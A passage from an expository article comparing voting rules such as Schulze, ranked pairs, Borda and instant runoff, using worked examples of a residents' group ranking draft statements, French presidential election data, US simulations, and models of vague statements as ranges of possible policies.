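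C's worst defeat is milder than any other option's, but the margins don't determine how many people rank C last. The next table shows two groups of thirty residents whose different ballots both produce the margins above.

| Residents in group 1 | Ranking | Residents in group 2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, C, B, D | 6 | C, A, B, D |
| 7 | A, B, C, D | 7 | C, B, D, A |
| 7 | B, C, D, A | 4 | A, B, C, D |
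| 2 | B, D, C, A | 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 4 | D, C, A, B | 2 | B, D, A, C |
| 6 | D, A, C, B | 10 | D, A, B, C |

Nobody in group 1 ranks C first or last. The Schulze rule still elects C, the kind of winner that critics of Condorcet voting have in mind. Ranked pairs and Borda elect A, which has eleven first places and nine last places.

In group 2, twelve residents rank C last, the most for any draft, and nobody ranks B last. But the margins are the same, so the winners are too. The Schulze rule elects C, and none of the three rules elects B.

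The Schulze rule tends to limit a different kind of objection, that a large majority preferred some other option. If either group sends A, 19 of its 30 members can complain that they preferred D. If it sends C, the largest majority with a similar complaint is the 17 who preferred A. Markus Schulze, who proposed the rule in 1997, argues in *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) that a good voting method should minimise the number of "overruled" voters. An older rule, usually called MinMax, does this directly by electing the option whose worst defeat is mildest. Schulze presents his rule as a slight modification of MinMax that avoids some of its faults, such as its vulnerability to near-duplicate candidates.

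The modification occasionally changes the winner. In one of Schulze's examples, with 97 voters and six options, the MinMax winner's worst defeat is 56 to 41, the Schulze winner's is 57 to 40, and the ranked pairs winner's is 59 to 38. Even here, only the MinMax winner has a narrower worst defeat than the Schulze winner.

With three options, the Schulze rule and ranked pairs agree unless there are ties, because both in effect discard the smallest win in the cycle. Schulze reports random simulations from 2009 in which the two rules chose the same winner 98.5 per cent of the time with four options and 90 per cent with seven. The Schulze rule and MinMax agreed more often, 99.7 per cent of the time with four options and 98.9 per cent with seven.

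Those figures include elections without a cycle, in which the two Condorcet rules always agree. Schulze also ran simulations in which every option belonged to one large cycle. In these, the Schulze rule and ranked pairs agreed in 87 per cent of cases with four options and 58 per cent with ten. The Schulze rule and MinMax agreed in 95 and 92 per cent, respectively. These cycles are random, but the results suggest that, when a cycle occurs, the choice between the Schulze rule and ranked pairs matters more if there are many drafts.

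### Borda and polarising candidates

The example of the five residents shows that Borda can pass over an option that divides the group. Barbaro (2025), in *Election methods and political polarization*, looked for a general result using a model with three candidates and three groups of voters. The supporters rank candidate A first, the despisers rank A last, and the moderates, who are the smallest group, can rank the candidates in any order. Neither of the two larger groups has half of the voters, and no two groups have the same ranking. Only eight patterns of opinion fit this description, if patterns that differ only by swapping the names of the other two candidates are counted as one.

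Barbaro calls a candidate polarising if one of the two large groups ranks them first and the other ranks them last. A is therefore always polarising, and in half of the patterns a second candidate is too. The main theorem is that whenever Borda elects a polarising candidate, so does plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and so does the Condorcet method if there is a Condorcet winner. The other two methods sometimes elect a polarising candidate when Borda doesn't.

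One pattern accounts for the difference between Borda and the Condorcet method. Suppose a town has 100 voters with these rankings.

| Group | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 42 | A, B, C |
| Despisers | 45 | B, C, A |
| Moderates | 13 | A, C, B |

A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, so A is the Condorcet winner, although 45 voters rank A last. Under Borda, B wins with 132 points to A's 110 because of the second-place rankings it gets from A's supporters. Only 13 voters rank B last.

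Barbaro also covers three-way cycles, which most well-known Condorcet-consistent rules resolve by discarding the smallest majority. In the one pattern that has a cycle, this always elects the candidate with the most first choices. Suppose 48 voters rank A > B > C, 40 rank B > C > A, and 12 rank C > A > B. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 88 to 12, and C beats A by 52 to 48. The Schulze rule and ranked pairs both discard C's narrow win and elect A, whom 40 voters rank last. Borda elects B, with 128 points to A's 108.

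In this model, however, a candidate whom nobody ranks last is always the Condorcet winner and can't lose under Borda, so the rules differ only when every candidate is somebody's last choice. The example of the five residents doesn't contradict this, because the three who want a £10 charge are more than half of the group and so fall outside the model.

### How much a second place should count

When there are three options, Borda is one of a family of rules that give one point for a first place, none for a last place and between zero and one point for a second place. Plurality voting gives nothing for a second place, Borda gives half a point and the anti-plurality rule gives a full point. The anti-plurality rule therefore elects the option with the fewest last places, which is by definition the least objectionable.

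Barbaro's second theorem is that, in this model, if some weight on second places elects a candidate who isn't polarising, every larger weight does too. In the town where 42 voters support A and 45 rank A last, B wins once a second place is worth more than about 0.24 points. Among the five residents, "Manage traffic fairly" wins once a second place is worth more than a third of a point. Borda gives half a point for a second place, so it elects B in the town and "Manage traffic fairly" among the residents.

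Borda's half point for a second place doesn't always elect the least objectionable candidate. An earlier draft of the article, *Electoral Methods and Political Polarization* (Barbaro, 2024), gives an example with two polarising candidates, A and B. Of 100 voters, 48 rank the candidates A, C, B, 32 rank them B, C, A, and 20 rank them B, A, C. B wins under the Schulze rule and ranked pairs because a majority ranks B first. Borda overrules that majority and elects A, whom 32 voters rank last. C is the least objectionable, with the fewest last places, but wins only if a second place is worth more than 0.8 points.

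Barbaro doesn't recommend the anti-plurality rule and thinks it unlikely to gain political support. The rule ignores which candidates voters like. If voters ranked statements, it would favour any wording too empty for anyone to rank last.

The theorems also assume that everyone in a group has the same ranking and votes honestly. The published proofs cover only three candidates, though Barbaro says that the main results hold with more. The results are weaker when the three groups are nearly equal in size, because a candidate can be ranked last by almost a third of voters without meeting the definition of polarising.

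### What a majority can force and what a minority can block

Kondratev and Nesterov compare voting rules by their majority power and veto power. They measure majority power by how many voters it takes to guarantee that one of those voters' favourite options wins, and veto power by how many it takes to guarantee that none of their bottom-ranked options wins. In both cases, a smaller number means more power.

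Under the Schulze rule and ranked pairs, any group with more than half of the voters can force a win for an option or block one, however many options there are. This is because both rules satisfy the mutual majority criterion. Under this criterion, if more than half of the voters rank some set of options above all the others, in whatever order, the winner must come from that set.

Borda doesn't satisfy the criterion, and its thresholds depend on the length of the list.

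| Options on the list | Share needed to force one favourite, Schulze and ranked pairs | Share needed to force one favourite, Borda | Share needed to block one option, all three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 66.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% | 50% |

A group needs slightly more than the share shown to be certain of the result. The three residents who wanted a £10 charge made up 60 per cent of their group, which is enough under the Condorcet rules but not under Borda. With ten statements, 85 per cent of voters could rank the same one first and still see it lose under Borda.

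Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that Borda is one of the best rules for protecting minorities, because it combines fairly high veto power with low majority power, which makes it harder for a majority to force a result. But its veto power is no higher than Schulze's, and it doesn't give a minority a veto. Under both rules, a majority can block the one option it likes least. Blocking two options out of four takes 62.5 per cent of voters under Borda but only half under the Condorcet rules.

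The two residents who ranked the £10 charge last could defeat it only because the other three ranked "Manage traffic fairly" second. If those three had ranked no charge second and the vague statement last, the £10 charge would have won under Borda with 6 points, ahead of no charge with 5. A minority's power to defeat an option under Borda therefore depends on the majority's second choices. The proportional veto core, which contains the options that no coalition can block, gives minorities a firmer guarantee because, with three options, slightly more than a third of the voters can rule one out.

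Kondratev and Nesterov also recommend a rule that Duncan Black proposed in 1958, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. It would make no difference for the five residents, because the £10 charge is the Condorcet winner. It would help a minority only in a cycle. Borda and the Condorcet rules may also differ less often than these examples suggest. Kondratev and Nesterov cite a 1992 study by Feld and Grofman, who found that Borda and Black's rule mostly select the same candidate in real elections.

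These thresholds describe guarantees in the worst case, so they don't show how often a majority gets its way in practice. They are also the same for the Schulze rule, ranked pairs and instant runoff voting, because all three satisfy the mutual majority criterion.

### How an extra option can change a Borda result

Kondratev and Nesterov give an example with 100 voters that shows what the mutual majority criterion rules out.

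| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 29 | A, B, C, D |
| 28 | B, A, C, D |
| 22 | C, D, A, B |
| 21 | C, D, B, A |

A majority, 57 of the 100 voters, prefer both A and B to C and D, so the mutual majority criterion requires A or B to win. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 51 to 49 and both C and D by 57 to 43. Borda instead elects C, the only option that nobody ranks last, with 186 points to A's 165.

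C wins under Borda only because the list includes D, which has no chance of winning. Without D, A would win with 108 points, followed by B with 106 and C with 86. Adding D gives C another 100 points, because every voter prefers C to D, but gives A and B only 57 each.

C and D are clones, meaning that every voter ranks them next to each other. A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone can't change the result, except by changing which of the clones wins. Schulze lists his own rule and ranked pairs among the methods that satisfy this condition, and Borda and MinMax among those that don't.

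Under Borda, clones can hurt a vague statement as well as help it. Suppose somebody adds "Charge cars £10, payable by phone" to the five residents' list, and everyone ranks it just below the original £10 statement. With four options, a first place is now worth three points. The original £10 statement now beats "Manage traffic fairly" by 11 points to 9, reversing the earlier result. If the addition had instead been "Manage traffic sensibly", and everyone had ranked it just below "Manage traffic fairly", the vague statement's lead would have grown from one point to three. The original £10 statement wins under the Schulze rule and ranked pairs in either case.

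This is a serious weakness for a group choosing among drafts, because the number of similar wordings has no natural limit. The Condorcet rules' protection covers only options that every voter ranks together. If one resident likes paying by phone and another hates it, the two £10 statements may be far apart on some ballots, in which case they are not clones in the technical sense. Some researchers questioned in 2026 whether independence of clones is the right requirement for statements at all.

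Both ranked pairs and the Schulze rule satisfy independence of clones, but only ranked pairs satisfies the stricter version defined in *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022). Ranked pairs works in rounds, adding the largest remaining win each time, whereas the Schulze rule has no natural order in which to compare its chains.

### Laplace's complaint about mediocre candidates

All the Borda results so far assume that people rank the options honestly. In his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that Borda's method would be the best one if voters judged only by merit. But he thought they often wouldn't, because even honest electors are tempted to put their favourite's most dangerous rivals at the bottom. This gives "a great advantage to candidates of mediocre merit".

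For example, nine residents might be choosing a statement to send. Five want a £10 charge and four want no charge. The list also includes "Manage traffic fairly" and "Keep traffic under review". Everyone would rather send a clear statement, even the other side's, than either vague one.

| Statement | Borda points with honest ballots | Borda points if everyone ranks the rival last |
|---|---|---|
| £10 charge | 23 | 15 |
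| No charge | 22 | 12 |
| Manage traffic fairly | 9 | 18 |
| Keep traffic under review | 0 | 9 |

With honest ballots, the £10 charge wins narrowly. Each side has a reason to move the other side's statement from second place to last. If everyone does so, and "Manage traffic fairly" moves up to second place on every ballot, it wins with 18 points, even though all nine residents prefer both of the clear statements to it.

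The Schulze rule and ranked pairs would still elect the £10 charge, because five of the nine residents rank it first. But both rules are vulnerable to this kind of voting when no statement has a majority of first choices. Suppose three residents favour a £10 charge, three favour £5 and three favour no charge, and everyone ranks "Manage traffic fairly" second to keep down both rivals. The vague statement then beats each of the others by 6 to 3. It is the Condorcet winner on the ballots cast, and the Schulze rule, ranked pairs and Borda all elect it.

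## How strongly do these rules favour centrists in elections and simulations?

Invented examples can make any rule look good or bad, so we look at how much the choice of rule affects centrists in real elections and in simulations based on survey data. The best-documented case is the French presidential election of 2007. France elects its president in two rounds, and only the top two candidates reach the second. Nicolas Sarkozy, on the right, won 31.18 per cent of the first-round vote, and the Socialist Ségolène Royal won 25.87. The centrist François Bayrou came third with 18.57 per cent, ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen on the far right with 10.44. Sarkozy then beat Royal in the second round with 53 per cent.

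Polls suggested that Bayrou would have beaten any of them head to head. *Election by Majority Judgment* (Balinski and Laraki, 2011) cites a poll from three days before the first round in which he led Sarkozy by 55 to 45, Royal by 58 to 42 and Le Pen by 80 to 20. That made him the Condorcet winner. He was also the Borda winner, since his percentages in the three matchups add up to 193, against 180 for Sarkozy, 164 for Royal and 63 for Le Pen.

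Bayrou's lead came from other candidates' supporters. In a poll a month earlier, 72 per cent of Royal's voters said they would back him against Sarkozy, and 75 per cent of Sarkozy's said they would back him against Royal. The £5 charge also won the first traffic vote with the support of people who preferred other options.

### The Orsay ballots

On the day of the first round, Balinski and Laraki ran an experiment at three polling stations in Orsay, a town near Paris. After voting officially, people could grade all twelve candidates on a six-step scale from "Excellent" to "Reject". Of the 2,360 people who voted, 1,752 took part, and 1,733 of their ballots were valid. Balinski and Laraki calculated the pairwise results from these grades, splitting a vote equally when someone graded two candidates the same. Bayrou beat Royal by 56% to 44% and Sarkozy by 60% to 40%.

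Unlike rankings, the grades also show how much people liked their second choice. Among voters who gave Royal their highest grade, 69 per cent graded Bayrou "Good" or better and only 6 per cent rejected him, while 45 per cent rejected Sarkozy. Among those who gave Sarkozy their highest grade, 64 per cent graded Bayrou "Good" or better and 8 per cent rejected him. Bayrou, the Condorcet winner, also had the lowest rejection rate of any candidate, at 7 per cent of all voters.

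This partly answers Slatky's suspicion that voters merely dislike such winners less than the alternatives. Most people on both sides thought fairly well of Bayrou ("Good" translates the French *assez bien*, which is closer to "fairly good"), but about a third of each group graded him "Acceptable" or worse. Balinski and Laraki argue more generally that second place means very different things on different ballots.

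### How often each rule elects the centrist

Bayrou won about 25 per cent of the official first-round vote in Orsay, a larger share than in the rest of France. To correct for this, Balinski and Laraki selected 501 ballots that closely matched the national result. They drew 10,000 random samples of 201 ballots from these and applied several rules to each sample, first with only the three main candidates and then with all twelve.

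| Rule | Bayrou's wins with 3 candidates | Bayrou's wins with 12 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 0 | 0 |
| Two rounds | 172 | 98 |
| Majority judgment | 4,402 | 4,326 |
| Condorcet | 8,390 | 8,329 |
| Borda | 8,659 | 9,976 |
| Adding up grades as points | 9,444 | 9,463 |

This centrist, Bayrou, fares very differently under the different rules. All 10,000 samples come from the same 501 ballots, cast in one election with one strong centrist, so the 84 per cent figure does not show how often Condorcet rules elect centrists in general. The results suggest that Bayrou beats every rival on the full 501 ballots, in which case a Condorcet rule would elect him. He loses some samples because a random draw of 201 ballots can favour Sarkozy. The table therefore measures how secure Bayrou's lead was under each rule, and provides little evidence about elections with other candidates.

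Borda's result depended most on the number of candidates. With three candidates, Sarkozy won 1,122 samples, but with twelve he won none. The nine extra candidates had no chance of winning, but most stood well to the left or right. Voters on both sides ranked Bayrou above most of them, which gave him more points. The extra candidates hardly affected the Condorcet result. Only 129 samples with three candidates and 114 with twelve produced a majority cycle.

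Balinski and Laraki have a stake in this comparison because they advocate majority judgment, which elects the candidate with the highest median grade. They present it as a healthy middle course between rules that exclude centrists and rules that nearly always elect them. The pairwise results also depend on their decision to split a voter's vote between two candidates given the same grade. In this data, 23 per cent of voters graded Bayrou and Royal equally, and 18 per cent graded Bayrou and Sarkozy equally.

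However, an experiment with ranked ballots in Faches-Thumesnil, a small town in northern France, gave a similar result on the same day. Bayrou beat Royal there by 60 to 40, but Sarkozy by only 52 to 48. Only 41 per cent of the valid ballots ranked all twelve candidates, and more than half ranked six or fewer.

These voters' preferences did not fit Black's theorem exactly, because no ordering of the twelve candidates makes every Orsay ballot single-peaked. An earlier experiment by Balinski and colleagues, during the 2002 election, shows how far voters can depart from a single scale. Participants marked as many of the 16 candidates as they wished. If they had all seen the candidates in the same order and marked an unbroken stretch around their favourite, at most 137 different ballots would have been possible, but the 2,587 valid ballots included 813. Even so, Balinski and Laraki found that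 preferences among the main candidates in 2007 were almost single-peaked, with Bayrou in the middle.

### Was 2007 typical?

Lemennicier, Lescieux-Katir and Grofman (2008) examined the eight French presidential elections from 1965 to 2007 in *When Does the Candidate Supported by the Median Voter Win?* They concluded that 2007 was "essentially unique" in eliminating the median voter's candidate, at least after allowing for differences in turnout between the two rounds. This suggests that a Condorcet rule would rarely have given France a different president.

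*The 2007 French Presidential Election* (2010), by the same three authors, explains how they placed the candidates. They sorted candidates into five blocs, from extreme left to extreme right, and used the first-round votes to locate the median voter. The winners in 1965, 1974, 1981, 1988 and 1995 were all closer to the median than their second-round opponents.

In 1969, Alain Poher's position almost exactly matched the median voter's, and he reached the second round. But the Communist candidate asked his supporters to abstain, the number of valid votes fell by well over a third, and the right-wing candidate, Georges Pompidou, won. Lemennicier and colleagues count this as a win for the median of those who actually voted. A Condorcet rule might have elected Poher if the Communists' supporters had ranked him above Pompidou.

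The 2002 election is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. Lemennicier and colleagues say that the Socialist Lionel Jospin had moved close to the median voter, yet he came third, behind Jacques Chirac and Le Pen. According to Balinski and Laraki, Jospin led Chirac in seven of the last eleven Sofres polls, trailed in two and tied in two. He could well have beaten both finalists.

Lemennicier and colleagues place Édouard Balladur to the right of Chirac, the winner in 1995, but acknowledge that the election could look like another exception if Balladur belonged on Chirac's left. A Condorcet rule would therefore probably have changed the result in 2007 and might have done so in up to three of the other seven elections. In the remaining four, the existing rules seem to have chosen the candidate closest to the median anyway.

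### Simulated American elections

Simulations can test many more sets of candidates than real elections provide. Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024), in *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, based theirs on a national survey of more than 50,000 Americans. For each state, they placed voters on a line from −0.5 on the left to 0.5 on the right, according to how strongly the survey respondents identified with a party. They then picked four voters at random as the candidates and had every voter rank them from nearest to farthest. They repeated this 100,000 times for each state.

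In every state, the Condorcet winners were closer to the median voter on average than the instant-runoff winners were, as Foley explained on Election Law Blog when a draft came out. The gap was much larger in states where voters formed two opposing camps.

Black's theorem guarantees part of this result. Because the simulated voters rank candidates by distance, the Condorcet winner is always the candidate closest to the median voter. The simulations therefore measure how far instant runoff falls short of this when the theorem's conditions hold, not whether Condorcet rules select median candidates.

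Atkinson and Ganz (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting and Political Polarization*, explain why ranked-choice voting can fail to elect a moderate. Suppose a moderate stands at the median, 0, and her rivals stand at −0.4 and 0.4. Voters rank the moderate first only if they are between −0.2 and 0.2. If more than two-thirds of voters are outside that range, split evenly between the two sides, the moderate gets the fewest first choices and is eliminated in the first round, even though she would have beaten either rival head-to-head.

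Voters becoming more extreme doesn't always harm the moderate. If only voters already far from the centre move further out, the candidates drawn from among them also become more extreme, so voters in between may find the moderate closer. But Atkinson and Ganz conclude that the moderate's chances fall if voters generally move away from the centre, and they interpret the American data as this kind of shift.

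### Adding more realistic voters

McCune and colleagues changed the assumption that every voter turns out, knows exactly where the candidates stand and ranks them all. They tested the changes separately before combining them:

- With short ballots, voters rank only the candidates within 0.26 of their own position. McCune and colleagues chose this limit so that about a third of voters would rank just one candidate, as in many American ranked-ballot elections.
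- With abstention, people stay at home if no candidate is within 0.14 of them.
- With misjudged positions, each voter sees each candidate up to 0.14 to the left or right of the candidate's true position.

They also included the Bucklin rule, which starts by counting first choices. If nobody has a majority, it adds second choices, then third choices and so on, until at least one candidate has been counted on more than half of the ballots. The candidate with the highest total then wins.

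The table gives the winner's average distance from the median voter in four-candidate elections across the 50 states and the District of Columbia. A smaller number means a more centrist winner. The figures come from the version of the model in which voters mostly form two camps.

| Rule | Ideal voters | Short ballots | Abstention | Misjudged positions | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
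| Condorcet | 0.101 | 0.144 | 0.140 | 0.101 | 0.173 |
| Bucklin | 0.105 | 0.137 | 0.155 | 0.104 | 0.163 |
| Borda | 0.122 | 0.157 | 0.158 | 0.112 | 0.166 |
| Instant runoff | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.141 | 0.183 |
| Most first choices | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.203 | 0.212 | 0.203 |

With ideal voters, the instant-runoff winner is on average 41 per cent further from the median than the Condorcet winner. Short ballots alone reduce that difference to 3 per cent, abstention alone reduces it to 30 per cent, and all three changes together reduce it to 6 per cent. More than 99 per cent of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, so the choice between Condorcet rules, such as Schulze and ranked pairs, barely affects these figures.

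### Why short ballots hurt centrists

Centrists win pairwise contests with the help of voters whose first choice is someone else. Suppose a centrist at 0 faces a rival at 0.3, with 40 per cent of voters to the left of −0.26, 40 per cent to the right of 0.26, and the remaining 20 per cent spread evenly in between. Voters to the left of 0.15 are closer to the centrist, so if everyone ranks all the candidates, the centrist wins by about 56 per cent to 44.

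With short ballots, the 40 per cent on the left are too far from both candidates to rank either. The rival still has 44 per cent, but the centrist now has only 16. The result is mirrored when the centrist faces a rival at −0.3. Short ballots change instant runoff results less, because instant runoff often eliminates centrists before it counts the lower preferences that would have helped them.

Alaska's 2022 special election for the US House of Representatives shows how few voters it may take to change the Condorcet winner. Nick Begich stood between Mary Peltola on his left and Sarah Palin on his right. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but instant runoff eliminated him because he had the fewest first choices, and Peltola won. McCune and colleagues calculate that Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner instead if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only Palin. Palin had asked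 her supporters to rank nobody else, and 36 per cent of them complied.

### Can Borda and Bucklin be more centrist?

When McCune and colleagues combined all three changes, Condorcet rules didn't produce the most centrist winners in any state. Bucklin produced them in 29 places, Borda in 21 and instant runoff in one, Vermont. But the differences are small. In the version of the model with a third, moderate camp, the average distances were 0.130 for Borda, 0.133 for Condorcet, 0.134 for Bucklin and 0.144 for instant runoff.

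In one set of simulated elections in Michigan, with three camps and all three changes, instant runoff and Condorcet chose different candidates about 35 per cent of the time, even though their winners were about equally far from the median on average. The Condorcet winners were more often on the conservative side of the median.

With ideal voters, Borda's winners were further from the median than Condorcet's. In the French data, however, Borda elected the centrist more often than Condorcet did, as Barbaro's theorem about polarising candidates might suggest. The results probably differ because Bayrou had minor candidates on both sides of him, while four randomly chosen candidates may nearly all be on the same side.

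For example, suppose 55 voters are at 0 and 45 are at 0.2, and the candidates are at −0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The candidate at −0.1 is closest to the median voter and beats each of the others by 55 to 45. But Borda elects the candidate at 0.2, who gets 245 points to the first candidate's 165, because every voter prefers the candidate at 0.2 to the two further right. A list of statements could be just as lopsided if most of the drafts took the same side.

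### How far the simulations apply to ranked statements

McCune and colleagues present their work as a warning about ideal assumptions and don't recommend a particular rule. They acknowledge that voters might rank more candidates under a Condorcet rule, though they see no strong reason to expect it. Their distance limit may also make some voters' ballots too short. For example, a far-left voter might dislike both a moderate and a strong conservative but still rank the moderate to make sure the strong conservative comes last.

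When groups choose statements, whether short ballots matter depends on how the system collects rankings. If people have to rank a long list by hand, many may stop early, as they did in Faches-Thumesnil. If the system requires a full ranking, or a model predicts one for each member, there are no short ballots. The results for ideal voters are then a better guide, if members judge the statements mainly by their position on one scale.

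Misjudged positions could matter more in a small group. They changed about 55 per cent of the ballots in simulated four-candidate elections, yet the average distance of Condorcet winners stayed at 0.101 because, with 100,001 voters, errors in one direction largely cancel errors in the other. With only nine residents, the errors may not cancel. In the first traffic vote, the £5 charge won both of its pairs by one vote, so one resident who misread a statement could have changed the result.

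### Position but not commitment

This evidence supports the claim that Condorcet rules tend to elect centrists, particularly when two large camps squeeze a candidate between them and most voters rank everyone. It doesn't show whether those centrists were vague. In the simulations, each candidate is a point on a line, so every voter would be indifferent between a candidate at 0 with a costed programme and one at 0 who has promised nothing definite.

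The French studies don't measure commitment either. Lemennicier and colleagues sort candidates by bloc, and the Orsay ballots record how good a president each voter thought a candidate would be. A grade of "Good" for Bayrou looks the same on the ballot whether the voter gave it because she liked his specific proposals or because she found nothing in them to object to.

Electing a person also differs from adopting a text. A president who campaigned on a vague programme still has to make definite decisions in office, and voters may trust the candidate to make them well. If the residents' association adopts a statement that doesn't specify the hours of a traffic charge, it leaves that decision to the council. Voters might therefore accept vagueness in a candidate that they would reject in a statement, or they might not notice it in either.

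## Is the median statement also the vaguest one?

We can separate a statement's position from its commitment by treating the statement as the range of charges that would satisfy it. The centre of the range, c, is the statement's position, and a smaller half-width, w, means more commitment. "Charge cars £5" has a centre of £5 and a half-width of zero. "Charge cars between £4 and £6" has the same centre but a half-width of £1. "Manage traffic fairly" is compatible with every charge the nine residents are considering, from £0 to £10, so its centre and half-width are both £5.

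In *Projection Effects and Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition*, Jensen (2007) models politicians' vague promises in the same way and assumes the winner must carry out some policy within the promised range. In the residents' case, the council would pick the charge.

A range can be narrow anywhere on the scale, but a very wide one must be centred near the middle. If nobody would consider a charge below zero or above £10, a range that extends £4 either side of its centre must be centred between £4 and £6, and the range that covers the whole scale is centred at £5. The vaguest possible statement is therefore always in the middle of the scale, which may be why people associate the middle with vagueness. But the precise statement "Charge cars £5" is also in the middle, and the median opinion may be elsewhere, as it was in the committee whose median was £3.

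### Neutral readers

A neutral reader thinks the council is equally likely to choose any charge in the statement's range, which runs from c − w to c + w. Suppose she wants a charge of x, and her loss is the square of the gap between x and the charge she gets, so a gap of £4 is four times as bad as a gap of £2. Her average loss from the statement is then (x − c)² + w²/3.

To see why, let d be the difference between the council's charge and the centre of the range. The squared gap is (x − c)² − 2(x − c)d + d². Positive and negative values of d are equally likely, so the middle term averages to zero, and the average of d² over the range is w²/3.

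Only the first part of the loss depends on what the reader wants. The loss from vagueness is w²/3 for everyone, which is about 8.3 for "Manage traffic fairly". The residents who want £10 lose 25 from the £5 statement and 33.3 from the vague one. The resident who wants £5 loses nothing from the £5 statement and 8.3 from the vague one, so all nine residents prefer the £5 statement.

The precise median also beats ranges with other centres. By Black's theorem, a majority prefers it to any other precise charge c, and everyone in that majority prefers it even more strongly to a range centred on c.

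However, a vague statement can beat a precise one that is far from the median. "Manage traffic fairly" beats both the £10 charge and no charge by 5 to 4. If nobody had written a £5 statement, the vague one would have been the Condorcet winner, even though every resident would have preferred a £5 charge to it.

### Hopeful and fearful readers

A hopeful reader assumes that the council will choose whichever charge in the range is closest to the one she wants. Her loss is max(0, |x − c| − w), which is the distance from the charge she wants to the near end of the range, or zero if that charge is inside it. Widening a range around the same centre therefore never increases her loss. All nine residents have zero loss under "Manage traffic fairly", while eight of them lose £5 each under the £5 statement.

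A fearful reader expects whichever charge in the range is furthest from the one she wants, so her loss is |x − c| + w. Her loss rises by a pound for each pound added to the half-width w.

The table ranks the four statements under each reading and shortens "Manage traffic fairly" to "Fairly". The resident who wants £5 prefers £10 to no charge, as on her original ballot.

| Readers | 4 who want £10 | 1 who wants £5 | 4 who want no charge | Condorcet winner |
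|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | £10 > £5 > Fairly > £0 | £5 > Fairly > £10 > £0 | £0 > £5 > Fairly > £10 | £5 |
| Hopeful | £10 = Fairly > £5 > £0 | £5 = Fairly > £10 > £0 | £0 = Fairly > £5 > £10 | Fairly |
| Fearful | £10 > £5 > Fairly = £0 | £5 > £10 > Fairly = £0 | £0 > £5 > Fairly = £10 | £5 |

If the readers are hopeful, the vague statement wins even if everyone breaks ties in favour of the precise text. Nobody then ranks it first, but it beats the £5 charge by 8 to 1 and each of the other two by 5 to 4. It also wins under Borda. If the readers are fearful, it loses to all three rivals.

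The £5 statement and the vague one have the same centre, so the rule's tendency to pick the median doesn't explain why one beats the other. The result depends on how residents expect someone to fill in the missing detail.

### When a gamble beats the median

The idea of treating vagueness as a gamble comes from political science. Shepsle (1972), in *The Strategy of Ambiguity*, described an ambiguous candidate as a lottery over positions with known odds, and extended Black's theorem to such lotteries. According to Jensen's summary of the main result, a lottery whose average is the median position can beat the median if a majority of voters are risk-loving over an interval that contains the median. A risk-loving person prefers a gamble to getting its average outcome for certain. Squared losses make people risk-averse, which is why the neutral readers rejected vagueness.

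If a resident's loss is the square root of the gap instead, each extra pound away from her ideal adds less to her loss than the one before. The residents who want £10 then lose 2.24 from a £5 charge but only 2.11 on average from "Manage traffic fairly". Those who want no charge have the same losses, so the vague statement beats the £5 one by 8 to 1.

The only vote for the £5 statement comes from the resident who wants exactly £5. Tomz and Van Houweling point out in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009) that even a risk-loving voter prefers a precise candidate at her own ideal point, because a gamble can't improve on it.

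Three years before Shepsle, Zeckhauser's *Majority Rule with Lotteries on Alternatives* (1969) described a club with fifty football fanatics, fifty ballet enthusiasts and one lover of musicals. Both large groups dislike musicals almost as much as they dislike each other's favourite. The musical beats both football and ballet in pairwise votes, but it would lose by 100 to 1 to a coin toss between them.

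Zeckhauser also worked out when the median is safe in a group of three voters, one at each end and one in the middle. Each end voter scores the middle option on a scale from 0 for her worst option to 100 for her favourite. A score of 70 means she would turn down any lottery that gives her favourite less than a 70 per cent chance. If the two scores add up to more than 100, no lottery between the extremes can attract both voters. The median is therefore safe with scores of 70 and 60, but loses to a coin toss with scores of 40 and 20. The residents at both ends would give the £5 charge a score of 75 with squared losses and about 29 with square-root losses.

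A lottery that beats the median can also be beaten. Zeckhauser proved that, apart from ties, no lottery can beat every definite option and every other lottery. In the club, football beats the coin toss by 51 to 50 if the member who loves musicals prefers football to ballet. Since the coin toss beats the musical and the musical beats football, the three options form a majority cycle.

The same thing happens with the square-root losses if "Charge cars £7" is added to the residents' list. The £7 charge beats "Manage traffic fairly" by 5 to 4, with the votes of everyone who wants £5 or £10, but loses to the £5 charge by 5 to 4. There is no longer a Condorcet winner, and under the Schulze rule the vague statement ties with the £7 charge. A vague text can therefore win outright on a short list and stop doing so when more precise alternatives are added.

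A lottery with known odds is also a questionable model of vague wording. Jensen reports the political scientist Benjamin Page's objection that candidates don't state their positions in a form that voters could easily perceive as objective probabilities. "Manage traffic fairly", for example, gives no odds for a £7 charge. Tiemann (2025) found in survey experiments that only unknown odds put voters off, and argues in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty* that known and unknown odds need separate models.

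### A little hope can be enough

People can prefer a vague text without loving risk or being completely hopeful. Jensen assumes that voters are risk-averse, but interpret a vague position as closer to their own views if they like the candidate and further away if they don't. He proves that a candidate liked by a strict majority can beat a rival at the median by promising a sufficiently narrow range around it. For a narrow range, the gain from hopeful interpretation grows in proportion to the width, while the loss from risk aversion grows with its square, so the gain is larger.

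Even if residents neither like nor dislike a draft itself, their trust in the council that will interpret it may affect their votes. Suppose each resident's loss is the square of the difference between the actual charge and the one they want. They see a 10 per cent chance that the council will choose the charge in the range closest to what they want, and otherwise treat every charge in the range as equally likely. The residents who want £10 and those who want no charge each have an expected loss of 24.6 from "Charge cars between £3 and £7", slightly less than the 25 from the £5 statement, so the range wins by 8 to 1. But "Manage traffic fairly" would give each of these eight residents an expected loss of 30, so it is still defeated by the £5 statement.

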